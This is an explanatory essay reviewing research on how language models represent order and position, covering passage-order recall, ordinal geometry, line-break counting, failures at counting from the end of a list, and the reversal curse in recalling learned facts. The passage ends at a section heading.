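A language model can number the clauses of a short list, but the numbers become harder to tell apart as the list grows towards twenty clauses. A novel should be much harder, because it has thousands of sentences and little in the text indicates how far along each one is. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave models an entire novel, then two 50-word passages from it, and asked which passage came first. They traced the models' answers largely to one direction in one attention head. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model learns a positional code and uses it.

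*Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (2024) adapted this task from tests in which psychologists ask people which of two things happened first.

### Ninety-seven readers

The novel was *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, about 60,000 words long. Pink and colleagues recruited members of Goodreads, a website for readers, who had finished the book in the previous 30 days. Each person judged about ten pairs of passages. They kept only the people who correctly answered at least three of four questions about the plot, which left 97 readers and 990 judgements.

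The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They removed dates and chapter numbers from the text. They showed the models each pair of passages in both orders, to cancel out any preference for answering A or B.

People were close to chance when the passages were near each other and became more accurate as the distance grew. Both models showed the same pattern and reached at least 70% accuracy for passages far apart. The smaller model did not differ significantly from people at any distance, while the larger one did better than people on passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart. But only the overall curves are similar. People had read the book over days and were tested up to a month later, whereas the models still had every word in their context.

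A reader could solve this task by working out the plot, since the murder has to come before the solution. To find out whether the models did this, Pink and colleagues cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled the blocks, in four different ways. The models' accuracy did not change significantly, and it still rose with distance. The plot was therefore not their main cue. Nor had they simply memorised the book in training, because the shuffled versions were new. (Nobody has asked people to read a shuffled novel, so the readers may well have relied on the plot.)

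The evidence against chaining comes from the mechanism and from the effect of distance. Shuffling the sentences does not rule out chaining, because each sentence still has a neighbour and a model could link the two as it would in the original text.

### One direction in one head

Pink and colleagues had the models read 60,000 random nouns and averaged each head's values, the vectors it hands over to later tokens, over every 50-word stretch. They then found the direction $w$ along which these averages varied most, and gave each stretch a score:

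$z = w \cdot \bar{v}$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the stretch's average value. In some heads, sorting the stretches by this score nearly recovered their order in the text. The same directions also worked on a House of Commons transcript and on the shuffled novels, so they do not depend on what a text is about.

A head might carry this information when a passage reappears only because an earlier head has already retrieved it. The researchers therefore looked for a head in which one direction ordered both the stored values and the head's output at the repeated passages. A single head stood out in each model. In the smaller one it was head 11 in layer 8, and in the larger one head 21 in layer 14. The process appears to work like this:

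1. As the model reads the novel, the head stores values whose component along $w$ shifts steadily from the beginning of the text to the end.
2. When a passage reappears in the question, the head attends to the original. In the smaller model, 64% of its attention falls there, and in the larger one 39%.
3. The head's output therefore brings back the original passage's component along $w$.
4. The same happens for the other passage, and later layers can compare the two. Pink and colleagues did not trace this last step.

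They tested the account by changing the head's output $o$ at the repeated passages and nowhere else:

$o \to o + (\alpha - 1)(o \cdot w)\,w$

With $w$ of length one, setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the component along $w$, and values above 1 amplify it. Removing it lowered the accuracy of both models by 10 to 15%, to near chance. Average accuracy must have been fairly low already, since many of the pairs were close together. The researchers repeated the test on every head in the smaller model and found that no other head was necessary for high accuracy. In the larger model they tested 180 heads, and removing the corresponding direction from some of the other heads improved the answers, perhaps because those heads interfere.

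Amplifying the direction in the smaller model's main head by a factor of 1.75 raised accuracy by up to 9%. This gain is more convincing than the loss of accuracy, because many kinds of damage make a model worse, but few arbitrary changes make it better at judging what the direction supposedly encodes.

### Switching off RoPE

RoPE is not applied to the values, so they can contain position only if earlier layers have written it into the residual stream. This makes the result more interesting than if the head were only reading back the positional encoding that the architecture supplies.

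Pink and colleagues switched RoPE off in the smaller model and gave it sequences of 94,000 random tokens. The head's values still encoded the order, somewhat better than with RoPE on. The direction encoding the order had a similarity of 0.69 to the one from the main experiment, where 1 would mean identical. The similarity was the same with RoPE on, so the difference between the directions probably comes from the new material, not from the lack of RoPE. An untrained copy of the model had little of this order information, with or without RoPE, which suggests that training produces most of it.

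Without RoPE, the information most likely comes from one-way attention, which the early heads of GPT-2 small also rely on. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy propose that one-way attention makes the vectors of nearby tokens more alike than those of distant ones, so a network could work out positions from the similarities. They found this pattern in some untrained transformers as well, so training may strengthen a weak signal that the architecture already provides.

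The researchers did not ask the model to judge passages with RoPE switched off, because switching it off disrupts the model's output in general. The stored code remains when RoPE is off, but the head might still need RoPE to find the original passage.

### Why distance should make the task easier

Suppose a memory of a text is used to judge which of two passages came first. A positional memory gives an estimate of each passage's place. If the errors in those estimates have a standard deviation of five places, neighbouring passages are hard to order and distant ones are easy. With a chained memory, judging the order means following the links from one passage to the other. If each link works 90% of the time and any failure leads to a guess, accuracy falls as the passages get further apart.

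| Distance in passages | Accuracy with noisy positions | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 95% |
| 5 | 76% | 80% |
| 10 | 92% | 67% |
| 20 | over 99% | 56% |

The error rates are invented, but the two curves slope in opposite directions whatever the rates are. Pink and colleagues' models follow the first.

The second curve also occurs, both in people and in most of the language models tested. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, taught 40 people an order of seven items and then asked them to compare pairs from it. Accuracy rose with the distance between the two items in the order. The same people then compared new items, with only the relations between neighbours on the screen, such as "Leo is taller than Max". They had to combine these relations, and accuracy fell with distance while response times rose steeply.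 In 15 of 18 language models, accuracy likewise rose with distance for orders learned in training, such as countries by population, and fell with distance for orders stated in the prompt.

In one of these models, Qwen3-32B, the two methods depended on different parts of the network. Erasing the direction that encoded rank harmed comparisons of familiar items but not step-by-step reasoning about the prompt. Removing 32 attention heads that read the stated relations harmed the step-by-step reasoning but not the comparisons.

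The models didn't treat the novel like the new items, even though both were in the prompt. The order of the novel's passages is the order of the text itself, which the model receives as it reads. With heights, the text describes the order one pair at a time, and the model has to assemble it.

Other accounts also predict the distance effect, so it doesn't prove that the model uses a positional code. In an ordinal memory, for example, two items far apart differ more in strength than two neighbours do. A blended context of earlier words also drifts, so distant passages would have more distinct contexts. But a context made of words should differ between a parliamentary debate and a list of nouns, and one direction ordered both. The two texts could share a fading trace of the start, which several positional theories use to represent position.

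### An order learned from neighbours

The experiment with passages from a novel cannot control what a model learned in training. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained small transformers from scratch on a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 items, using only comparisons between neighbours, such as whether the third item comes before the fourth. The test used only pairs of items farther apart, which the training had not included.

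If the model stored each comparison as a separate fact, it would have no answer for the distant pairs. Singh argues that a common training method, weight decay, pushes it towards something better. Weight decay penalises large numbers in the network. Suppose the model gives item i a score $s_i$ and needs a gap of at least $\gamma$ between neighbours to answer correctly. The smallest scores that satisfy this are

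$s_i = \gamma\left(i - \frac{N-1}{2}\right)$

for N items counted from zero. These lie at equal intervals on a line, and anything the vectors contain besides the score only adds to the penalty. Two items that are d places apart then differ by $\gamma d$, so the model should be most confident about the pairs least like its training examples.

The vectors did form a line. With 15 items, an item's place along the vectors' main direction had a correlation of 0.96 with its true rank. The model answered distant pairs correctly, and its confidence kept rising with distance even where accuracy was already at its maximum. The line did not form without weight decay.

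The items at the two ends were farther from their neighbours than the formula predicts. Singh attributes this to their having only one neighbour, but the formula already accounts for that. A better explanation may be that real training rewards gaps wider than $\gamma$. The end gaps would then widen most, because widening one moves only a single item away from zero, while widening a gap in the middle moves half the items.

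The experiment is a cleaner test than the one with the novel in some ways and a weaker one in others. A single-layer model has little room to follow a chain of fourteen links, so it was unlikely to solve the task by chaining. Singh also reports results from the point in training when accuracy on distant pairs peaked, and both that accuracy and the line deteriorated afterwards. Nobody altered the line to see whether the answers would change.

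Whether a transformer represents an order as a line can depend on how it is trained. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared small transformers that learned one fixed order with others that got a new order in every prompt. The fixed-order models developed a line and showed a distance effect. The others, when trained only on neighbouring pairs, developed induction heads that looked up the pair in the prompt and copied its answer. These models performed at chance on distant pairs unless the pair included an item from either end of the order. When distant pairs were added to the training, the models learned to answer them but still showed no distance effect.

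Singh also examined a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found that its representations of digits lie roughly along a line, as do those of words describing size. Months, which form a cycle, fit a line less well. The three lines were nearly at right angles to each other. The head that orders passages uses one direction for every text, presumably because every text has a beginning and an end, whereas the order of the digits is unrelated to the order of the months.

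### Counting characters on a curve

A single direction is enough to tell an early chapter from a late one, but some tasks need more precise positions. Emails and old documents often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict these breaks, a model has to know how many characters are in the current line, but it receives tokens of varying length and no information about their letters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

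Averaging the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 gives a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. Ten overlapping features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. Features for later positions in the line cover wider ranges, so the code is less precise at higher counts.

Because the curve bends through several dimensions, it can keep the vectors for 150 counts at similar lengths and still separate neighbouring counts. A straight line would require either very long vectors or gaps too small to survive noise. The curve also lets attention heads compare two counts by rotating one curve against the other. Some heads align the current count with a slightly larger line width, so they attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they indicate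 how many characters remain.

In one example, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line. The researchers could control whether the model broke the line by replacing the count with that of a shorter or longer line, changing only the six dimensions. Deleting those dimensions had a large effect only where a line break came next.

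To count characters, heads in the first layers estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiply by an average of about four characters per token, and correct for long or short words. Other strings can disrupt the count if these heads treat them like line breaks. One such string is "@@", which marks a place in records of code changes. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the aluminum text, some of these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break.

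It isn't clear how far this geometry extends. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for it in how three smaller models represent four other quantities, including bracket depth and position in a table. They found similar curves when the current token was enough to determine the quantity. When a model had to combine information from several places, the representations were more complicated or had no clear order. That is a little surprising, since counting characters also requires combining information across a line.

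### Word number and token index

Words raise the same problem as characters, because a word can be one token or several. The fourth word in a sequence might begin at the fourth token or the tenth. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* (July 2023), Nanda tested whether GPT-2 small tracks word number separately from the token index. Each prompt had a fixed opening followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. Nanda trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the word number from the activation at the end of each word.

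The probe's guesses favoured the right word number even among tokens with the same index, most clearly for the first few words. But Nanda stresses that this was an afternoon's work. The training data let the probe use the token index as a partial clue. Another clue was that a token that both begins with a space and ends a word must be a one-token word. Nanda also did not test whether the model uses this information.

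Later work on larger models supplies some of the missing evidence. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that a probe could read a running count of items at every depth tested in six models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Shifting the count at every item, from the middle layers on, changed some models' answers. Shifting it at the prompt's last token had little effect, although the probe could read the count there too. In the last layer, transplanting the whole activation from another prompt carried over the first token of that prompt's answer, but transplanting only the component along the probe's direction never did. A model therefore doesn't necessarily use the position code that a probe can read, and nobody has shown that models use the readable code for word number.

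### Passages close together

The evidence from the novel includes such a test, but only for a narrow range of models and tasks. The two Llama models have similar designs and training. Pink and colleagues also tried 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Qwen models, on texts of only 8,000 tokens. One head again stood out in each model, and removing it lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% in Mistral and from 65% to 60% in Qwen. They consider these results preliminary.

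In another small experiment, the smaller Llama model had to put four passages from *The Picture of Dorian Gray* in order. The score was a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Length of the excerpt | Intact model | Main head removed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 25,000 words | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The head accounts for most of the model's ability to order passages in the long excerpt but only a little of it in the short one. Over a few hundred words, the model must rely mainly on other means, which could include links between neighbouring sentences.

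Reciting a list requires telling each word from the next, but the models were near chance on passages close together in the novel. Reciting by position also requires going from a place to an item. In this task, the passage is the cue, the head finds it by its content, and its place is the answer. A model could do this well and still be unable to say which sentence is at a given point in the book.

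## Finding the second-to-last item

Some models have trouble finding an item by its position even in a list of a few letters, if they have to count from the end. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 named the wrong second-to-last letter in the list X, V, Z, Y 27% of the time. The prompt asked for the letter alone, so the model could not write out any reasoning first. The model also usually failed to repeat the second-to-last branch of Python code that had only two branches. That failure is weaker evidence of trouble with position, because the prompt doesn't make clear whether a branch means the condition, the line under it, or both.

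### Counting from either end

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words. They asked for some items by counting from an end of the list. In the list K D X T L, the second letter from the start is D, and the second from the end is T. They asked for others by counting from another item, so two after D is T, and two before T is D. They also reversed each kind of request, giving the model an item and asking for its number. Every prompt included three solved examples, so the model could tell, for instance, whether to start counting at zero or one. As a control, they asked how many items a list contained.

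The table shows results for the smallest and largest models in the Qwen3.5 series they tested. The retrieval scores are for lists of 20.

| Task | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the items | 78% | 100% | – |
| Give the nth item from the start | 22.9% | 83.9% | 5% |
| Give the nth item from the end | 5.8% | 16.1% | 5% |

The smaller model did barely better than chance when counting from the end. The larger one was much better at counting from the start but still failed about five times in six from the end, although it always got the length of the list right. When asked to count from the end, the 4-billion-parameter model kept giving the same few answers, whichever position the question named.

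If a model is good at forward indexing, which means finding an item by its number from the start of a list, that is evidence for a positional code. The number in "the eighth item" is not on the list, so an induction head has nothing to match it with. A simple chain would have to follow seven links before the model wrote anything.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on lists of 20 letters. They report that backward retrieval was much worse than forward retrieval in the commercial models too, and that the GPT models were close to perfect at counting from the start. Both models have since been superseded, and nobody seems to have published the same test for their successors, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown.

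### Counts that go missing

Near-perfect counting isn't universal either. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven older open models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, to count lists of 3 to 15 items without solved examples. On lists of common words, accuracy ranged from 30% to 86%. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted every list of ten items but only 5% of lists of eleven, because it tends to replace an odd number with a nearby even one.

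When a model gave the wrong count, a probe could still read the right one from its activations 85 to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The model seems to have the right count but lose it in the last layers. So a network that answers a backward request wrongly may still have found the right position. Nobody seems to have run such a probe on backward requests.

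### Writing the steps out

Zhang and colleagues then let some Qwen models reason in writing for up to 256 tokens before answering. For the largest, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, average accuracy across two forward and two backward tasks rose from 63% to 94%. Nearly all of the gain came from the backward tasks. A 94% average means the model averaged at least 88% on those, even if it made no forward errors. The 2- and 4-billion-parameter models gained little or got slightly worse.

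Reasoning probably helps because it divides the request into steps the model can already do. The model could number the items as it writes them out, or copy the list backwards one link at a time, which models do fairly well with short strings. The researchers don't report which method the models used. The token limit may also have hurt the small models, since 256 tokens are enough to number twenty letters but leave little room to start over after a mistake.

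### A little training

Light fine-tuning also helped. Zhang and colleagues built a training set of 70,000 questions about positions in lists, tables and lines of code, with extra weight on backward requests and requests that count from another item. All four small models they trained with LoRA, which adds a small number of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, improved. Retraining every weight gave less consistent gains, but it used only a fifth of the data and a fifth of the learning rate, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

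The improvement carried over to a test in which the model had to evaluate a Python expression. In Python, positions start at zero and negative numbers count from the end. The examples below use the list xs = [2, 0, 3, 1], and the scores are for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

| Kind of expression | Example | Value | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | xs[1] | 0 | 93% | 99% |
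| Backward | xs[-2] | 3 | 17% | 71% |
| Arithmetic in the index | xs[1+2] | 1 | 22% | 68% |
| Several operations in a row | sorted(xs)[1] | 1 | 23% | 72% |
| Index taken from the list | xs[xs[1]] | 2 | 6% | 44% |

The overall score rose from 32.2% to 70.8%. There were only 20 test questions of each kind, so the scores in individual rows are imprecise. Other models gained less. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, went from 43.8% to 52.6%. Still, training on questions about order improved performance on code that the training questions did not ask about. LoRA does not change the network's design, so the design cannot be the only reason the scores were low before training.

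### Reading off a number or working one out

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for the gap, which they call speculation. As the model reads a list, it marks each item with a running number. To count the list, it reads the number on the last item. To find the eighth item, it looks for the number eight. But no item carries the label "third from the end", so the model has to calculate

$\text{position from the start} = L - n + 1$

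where L is the length of the list and n is the position from the end. In a list of 20, the third item from the end is number 18. The model needs two numbers and a subtraction before it can look anything up, and without written reasoning it has to do all this inside the network.

One-way attention is a good reason to expect the model to number items from the start. At the eighteenth letter, the model normally has no information that only two more will follow, so it can store "eighteenth" there but not "third from the end". Zhou's measurements fit this. The direction from the first fact to a later one stayed almost the same when Zhou removed all the facts after the later one, with a median similarity of 0.99. The code for a fact's place therefore doesn't depend on the length of the list.

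Questions that count from another item provide a further test, though Zhang and colleagues don't present them as one. To say how many places after D the letter T comes, a model must subtract one position from another, even though the question counts forwards. If subtraction is the difficulty, these questions should be hard too. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored only 15.2% on them with lists of 20, about the same as when it had to find the nth item from the end.

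Two other explanations fit less well. Later places in a list are harder for a model to tell apart, but the forward and backward requests covered the same places, so this alone cannot produce a gap between the two kinds of request. If a model stepped back through the list one link at a time, it should do worst on items near the start, which are the most steps away, but the larger Qwen3.6 models failed mostly in the middle.

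Transformers can learn to compare two positions when training rewards it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it estimates how many characters are left in a line. According to Gurnee and colleagues, even tiny models can learn to break lines, and text with fixed line widths is common in training data. Requests for the seventh item from the end are presumably much rarer. The character count is also approximate. A probe that read it from an early layer was typically off by about five characters. That error might often be harmless when the next word is short and the line has plenty of room, but it would be too large for picking one letter out of twenty.

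A more direct test would be to ask a model for the second-to-last item of a five-item list and check whether its activations then contain the code for "fourth". Researchers could run this test with the steering and patching methods from the binding experiments, but nobody seems to have tried it.

### Does RoPE hide the positions?

Zhang and colleagues' second claim is harder to accept. They argue that because RoPE rotates only the queries and keys, position never enters the values or the residual stream, which makes it difficult to subtract one position from another. They are right about RoPE, but other parts of the network can write position into the values or the residual stream. For example, the order code that Pink and colleagues found in their experiment with a novel is in a head's values and survives without RoPE. The claim also conflicts with the running-number explanation, which requires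 each item's number to be in the residual stream.

GPT-2 small gets positional information from one-way attention, and Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, show that models with RoPE do too. Suppose a head's scores depend only on the distance between two tokens, as RoPE intends. With tokens numbered from zero, the weight that token i gives to token j is

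$a_{ij} = \dfrac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}}$

where f is the score at each distance. The top of the fraction contains only the distance, but the sum underneath has one term for every token up to and including i, so it depends on how far along the text the head is. If the head attends evenly to everything, the first token gets a fifth of the attention from the fifth token and a twentieth from the twentieth.

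Llama and Mistral models put the same start marker before every text. Since the marker can attend only to itself, its vector is identical in every prompt. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed this at every layer they checked. A head that mixes in less of this fixed vector at each later position records position in the residual stream, where later layers could read it. This mechanism would also make later positions harder to tell apart, because shares of 1/5 and 1/6 differ much more than shares of 1/19 and 1/20.

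The effect can be measured by how much better the tokens' actual positions predict attention scores than the distance between tokens alone. Letting tokens attend to later ones removed 65% of this advantage in a small Llama model and about 90% in Qwen and Mistral. With that change in place, replacing the start marker with a random token removed 40% of the remaining advantage among Llama's first five tokens. These shares are approximate, because changing the attention pattern also changes everything the network computes afterwards.

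The effect was concentrated in the first 25 tokens, so it cannot by itself explain an order code that spans a novel. But Ruscio and colleagues measured attention scores, while Pink and colleagues measured stored values. The most likely explanation for both results is that training turns the weak signal from one-way attention into a code that works over long distances, since an untrained model had little of that code.

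Counting from the start also requires positional information, and the larger models do it well with the same RoPE. A lack of positional information therefore cannot explain why counting from the end is so much harder. A better explanation is that the models had too little training in combining two positions, and this fits the gains from fine-tuning.

### Asking a model about its own log

People who supervise AI agents often need to know about recent events, such as the second-to-last command an agent ran or the third line from the end of a file it edited. A model that picks the wrong entry will usually give a real command from the same log, so the answer looks plausible. A correct count of the entries doesn't show that the model found the right one either, since the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model counted perfectly and still failed most backward requests.

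Zhang and colleagues tested models on short artificial lists, mostly without letting them reason in writing, and did not test agents on their own logs. An agent that reasons at length or runs a program to look up the line should do better. The risk is greatest when a model answers immediately, such as when a small model screens transcripts for a larger one.

An ordinary program can return the second-to-last entry of a log exactly, so a supervisor should use one to check any claim a model makes about a position counted from the end. If a program numbers the entries before the model reads them, the model can also cite an entry's number, and the supervisor can look it up.

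## Recalling learned facts and texts in reverse

The lists in the earlier sections were in the prompt, where the model could attend to them directly. To recall facts and texts from training, a model has to rely on its weights. Models handle lists in the prompt better forwards than backwards. The gap can be much larger for learned facts, which models may recall well forwards but almost never backwards.

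### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-3 facts about invented people, for example that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. They trained it on 30 such facts, each phrased 30 ways, always with the description before the name. The largest version of the model answered correctly 96.7% of the time when a new question gave the description and asked for the name, but 0.1% of the time when the question gave the name and asked for the description.

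When the model had read a fact with the name first and was then given the description, it also failed, assigning the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set. Using larger models, phrasing the facts in more ways and adding other facts in both orders made no difference. But models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the failure comes from how training stores the fact, not from an inability to reverse it.

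The researchers found a smaller gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. This comparison is less controlled, because the researchers did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

People also find it harder to recite a poem or the alphabet backwards, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human failure as complete as GPT-3's.

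### Why the link runs one way

Training a model on "A is B" adjusts its weights to make B more probable after A. The model also learns to predict A, but only from the words before A, which don't include B.

A very simple model shows the effect on the weights. Let $W_{BA}$ be how strongly the input A supports the output B, and $W_{AB}$ how strongly the input B supports the output A. The loss for the sentence is $L = -\log p(B\,|\,A)$, and its gradients are

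$\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial W_{BA}} = -(1 - p(B\,|\,A)), \qquad \dfrac{\partial L}{\partial W_{AB}} = 0$

Training therefore increases $W_{BA}$ until B is almost certain to follow A, but leaves $W_{AB}$ unchanged. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) derives this asymmetry for one-layer transformers under some technical assumptions and describes it as a core reason for the reversal curse.

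The result is a chain that links each item only to the next. A list in the prompt is easier to reverse because attention can read it in either direction, whereas a weight has a fixed input and output.

Much of the information in a model's training text appears in both orders, which hides the reversal curse. But Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that it persists even with trillions of training tokens, because a few facts account for most mentions and the rest are rare enough that they may well appear in only one order. They trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once reversed, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact in the reversed copy. This made the models far better at reversal tasks.

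### Word order or understanding

A model might also fail because it hasn't learned that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families. Suppose a model was trained on the statement that A is the father of B, and on nothing else about the pair.

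| Question | Answer | Order of the names | Needs the inverse relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of A? | B | Same as in training | Yes |
| Who is the father of B? | A | Reversed | No |

In the best conditions, the models answered questions like the first correctly more than 95% of the time, which they should not have been able to do if they did not understand inverses. They did far worse when the question reversed the order, even though it used the same relation as the training sentence. The gap was about as large for symmetric relations such as "friend", where there is no inverse to understand.

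The training text also gave each person's job in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"), and for these facts the gap almost disappeared. This is strong evidence that word order was the main cause in these models, although the sentences came from a few templates and the researchers ran most conditions only once.

### One fact or two entries

Training in both directions could produce a single fact that the model can use either way, or it could add a second link. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two kinds of training that hide words. In one, the model fills each gap using the text on both sides. In the other, an ordinary left-to-right model reads a copy with gaps and then writes out the full text. The models saw many facts in both directions, but the test facts only as "A > B". The table shows how often they could supply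 A from B.

| Facts | Gap-filling model | Left-to-right model with gapped copies | Training that never hid A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the repair depends on hiding A in "A > B", which trains the models to find A from B. Ordinary training does not do this, and without hiding A, the models never answered a reversed question correctly.

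Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' activations just before they answered a forward question and just before they answered its reverse, and found that the two were far apart. A simple classifier also could not recognise the step from a fact to its own reverse. It confused this step with the step to an unrelated fact in the left-to-right model, and with the step to another fact about the same subject in the gap-filling model. The researchers conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as two entries, though they do not rule out a more complicated connection.

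The distances between activations are weaker evidence than the table. The model is about to output B in one case and A in the other, so the activations might differ even if it used the same stored fact in both.

A theory of masked diffusion models, which write by filling gaps in any order and suffer much less from the reversal curse, would also suggest two entries. Filling the gap in "___ is B" teaches a model to predict A when B is on the right, but the reversed question puts B on the left. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a one-layer model can apply what it learned to the reversed question. RoPE leaves the values unrotated, so what B contributes to predicting A is the same on either side. Training strengthens the weight $W_{AB}$, which the reversed question also uses. Predicting B from A still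 depends on a separate weight, $W_{BA}$.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, argue that a left-to-right model can learn the backward link without seeing any reversed facts. They add sentences that say only that A is A and B is B. A simplified case with one pair shows why this could work. With outputs as rows and inputs as columns, the weights are

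$W = \begin{pmatrix} W_{AA} & W_{AB} \\ W_{BA} & W_{BB} \end{pmatrix}$

Training on "A is B" alone requires only a large $W_{BA}$, say 1, and the other three entries can stay at zero. The added sentences require $W_{AA}$ and $W_{BB}$ to be 1 as well. In the model that Ma and colleagues analyse, gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. That sum is about 2.24 if $W_{AB}$ is 0 and exactly 2 if it is 1, so training also produces the backward link.

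In a real model with 1 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy on reversed questions from about zero to about 50%. But "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work, so the researchers had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". That sentence is fairly close to a reversed example, because it makes Alice the answer to a question about a wife. Accuracy also fell from nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers to 10% when they were three tokens long. The reversal curse is therefore not an inevitable result of left-to-right training, but this fix depends heavily on the wording of the sentences and the length of the names.

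### Recall and recognition

Newer models still have more trouble with reversed questions, though the gap is much smaller. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of these facts was that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks for what comes later in the source text, here the club, and a reverse question asks for the band.

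To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the answer, then had it either continue the passage or answer a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro passed this test for 95 to 98% of the facts. Among the facts it had stored, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions without written reasoning. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones.

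The gap vanished when the questions offered four possible answers. Nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the association in both directions and have trouble only recalling it.

Their result shows that the fact is in the model, but a forward link would be enough to produce it. Once "Oasis" is among the options, the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk and check that this matches the question. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, make the underlying point about lines of text, using Bayes' rule:

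$P(A\,|\,B) \propto P(B\,|\,A)\,P(A)$

A model with only forward links can compute the right-hand side for any given A, but it can't try every possible A. A multiple-choice question narrows the search to four candidates. This could also explain why Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Their prompts contained only the description, so the model had no name to start from.

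Written reasoning also helps, reducing GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. Across the models built for reasoning, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not reliably recall without it, and at most 20% of the facts that a model had not stored. It therefore probably works mainly by helping the model find what it has already stored. A model could, for instance, write down several bands and check each one, though the researchers did not establish that this happens.

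### The line before

Models show the same asymmetry with memorised texts. *Beyond Memorization* (2024) reports that models could easily give the next sentence in a memorised passage, but giving the previous one was much harder. Nwadike and colleagues found the same with the American national anthem. GPT-4 correctly gave the line after "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", but models given that next line and asked for the one before it often gave the wrong line.

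A chain with forward links can still reach the previous line if something connects the end of the text to its beginning. Nwadike and colleagues tested this with a small transformer that memorised sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79, in which the first number returns at the end. They then gave it 264, and it recovered 155 as follows:

1. The model wrote 79, because 79 had followed 264 in training.
2. The number 79 was now the latest item, and it had also been the first item in the sequence.
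3. The model wrote 155, because 155 had followed 79 at the start.

The model reached the item before 264 using only forward links. This also suggests the cue was an item rather than a position, because 155 was second in training but third in the test. The small models did this perfectly, even with dozens of other tokens between 264 and 79.

The route failed in one arrangement. Suppose the model has learned the sequences 79, 155, 264 and 264, 79, 310. After 264 and 79, it writes 310 because it has seen that exact pair before. The last two items together act as the cue, as in compound chaining.

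In real text, a title can connect the end to the beginning. The phrase "Star-Spangled Banner" appears 73 times in the Wikipedia article on the anthem, so it may come after the last lines as well as before the first. When different text follows a title in different places, the model has several possible continuations, and in the small experiments it chose each about equally often.

Nwadike and colleagues turned this idea into a two-step prompt. They first asked the model for the lines around the given one, and then to pick out the line before it. This worked for every rhyme, song and speech they tested, with both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The second step is easy once the lines are in the prompt. But the success does not show that the models recalled the lines through the title, because they could also have started reciting from an earlier line they remembered. All the texts were very well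 known, and the method may work less well with obscure ones.

### From Monday to Tuesday

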